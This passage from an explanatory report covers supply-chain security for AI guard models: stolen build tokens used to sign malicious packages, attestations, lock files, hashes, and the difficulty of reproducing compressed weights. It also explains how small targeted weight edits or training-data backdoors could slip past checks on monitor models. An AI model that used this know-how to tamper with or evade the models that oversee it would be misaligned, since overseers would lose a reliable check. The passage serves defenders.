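Signing does not protect users if an attacker steals the publisher's identity, because the attacker can then sign too. This happened in May 2026, in the campaign that also hit Guardrails AI. According to SLSA (2026), attackers compromised 84 package files from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript tools. They stole a login token from the memory of the machine running TanStack's build and used it to sign through Sigstore, so the malicious packages had valid attestations.

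StepSecurity, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, said the TanStack packages had valid SLSA Level 3 provenance records and that such a record "confirms which pipeline produced the artifact", not whether it behaved as intended. SLSA replies that the signatures were valid but the build service did not meet Level 3's isolation requirements. SLSA is right about its own standard, but its reply helps only operators who know which build services meet that standard, and a valid signature on the record does not show this.

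Provenance records can still help after an attack. Nesbitt recounts that when attackers compromised the computer-vision library Ultralytics in December 2024, the first malicious releases came through the project's real release job and had valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked token, and those releases had no attestations. Investigators could use this difference to tell the two routes apart.

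A missing record can also be a warning before installation. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* describes a Python lock file that lists the exact packages a program uses and the publisher PyPI reported for each one. If a new release comes from a different publisher or has no attestation, the software or a person reviewing the update can stop it. This would work against a direct upload like LiteLLM's in March if earlier releases had attestations. LiteLLM's earlier releases probably had none, because its pipeline was using a long-lived PyPI credential at the time.

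### Signatures that nobody checks

A signature doesn't protect an operator who never verifies it. OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026) reports from interviews with maintainers, security researchers and package users that most users put a package's usefulness ahead of its security. Less experienced users often lacked the context to interpret attestations. They also judged packages by signals such as download counts, which attackers can inflate. PyPI has responded with a security tab and clearer labels, live since November 2026. These should help people who look at them, but a monitor that restarts overnight downloads its files without anyone checking.

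Automatic checks answer the objection better. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that validates model signatures in Kubernetes, a common system for running containers across many machines. If an operator configures the system to refuse models that fail, nobody has to remember to run the check.

A strict rule requiring publisher signatures would block any guard model released without one. To avoid this, the operator can sign the whole folder, including the template and the recorded threshold, after the model passes the acceptance test. The signing key is kept away from the production machines, which accept only models with the operator's signature. This ensures that the monitor runs exactly what the operator tested, though it proves nothing about the original publisher.

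### A bad first copy

Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a hash in a lock file shows that the bytes have not changed, but not that they were ever the right ones. An operator who pinned the fake Privacy Filter on its first day would have reinstalled malware at every restart.

A hash from a separate source is a useful check on the first copy downloaded. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared each of its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the source code, searched them for signs of the malware, and published their hashes. Anyone who had pinned an older release could check their hash against the list.

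Hashes, signatures and provenance records don't help if the publisher's original model is bad. Google says its guarantee to users of signed models holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. To catch a bad original, the operator has to rely on testing and backdoor scanning, both of which have limits.

### Weights that are hard to reproduce

Users can check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing the result with the published file. Liu and Tsai note that more than 96% of the packages in one release of the Linux distribution Debian pass this test. Nobody can realistically check a large guard model this way, because training costs too much to repeat and a second run may produce slightly different weights, even on the same hardware.

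Compression takes far less computation than training, so it is easier to reproduce. Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF models on Hugging Face in August 2026 and looked for everything needed to recreate one compressed file from each. Of the 198 repositories with usable files, 148 had the original weights and any calibration data available. None of the 198 recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, partly because GGUF has no field for that information. The result therefore measures poor record-keeping rather than tampering.

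The environment matters because computers round numbers, and compilers differ in when the rounding happens. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers for 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. If it rounds after multiplying, 1.0201 becomes 1.02 and the answer is 0. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0001. A tiny difference can change how the compression software stores a whole block of weights.

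In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not recreate any of the main 4-bit files from the published information alone. When they supplied the missing rounding setting and, for some models, the exact compression recipe, they matched seven of eight files bit for bit on ordinary PC processors and five of eight on ARM processors. One compiler setting gave identical results on all the platforms they tested, but worsened perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by 0.06%. Publishers could therefore make many compressed copies checkable with little downside.

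Exact matches matter because approximate ones leave room for tampering. When Liu and Tsai allowed for harmless rounding differences, up to about 0.2% of the weights could change undetected in one test, and a carefully targeted edit could escape detection entirely. In the smallest Qwen3Guard model, 0.2% is 1.2 million weights.

A signature from whoever compressed the model cannot replace this comparison, because a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored copy. IBM's signature on the full-size model would not cover the compressed copy. An operator who can compress the signed original in-house does not have to trust a converter.

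Developers can record a training run as it happens, so that outsiders do not have to repeat it to verify it. Special hardware can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs, but outsiders then have to trust the hardware and the people who chose the inputs. Even a perfect record would show only that a known process produced the weights. If the training data contained a backdoor, the guard model would still have it, even with an accurate record.
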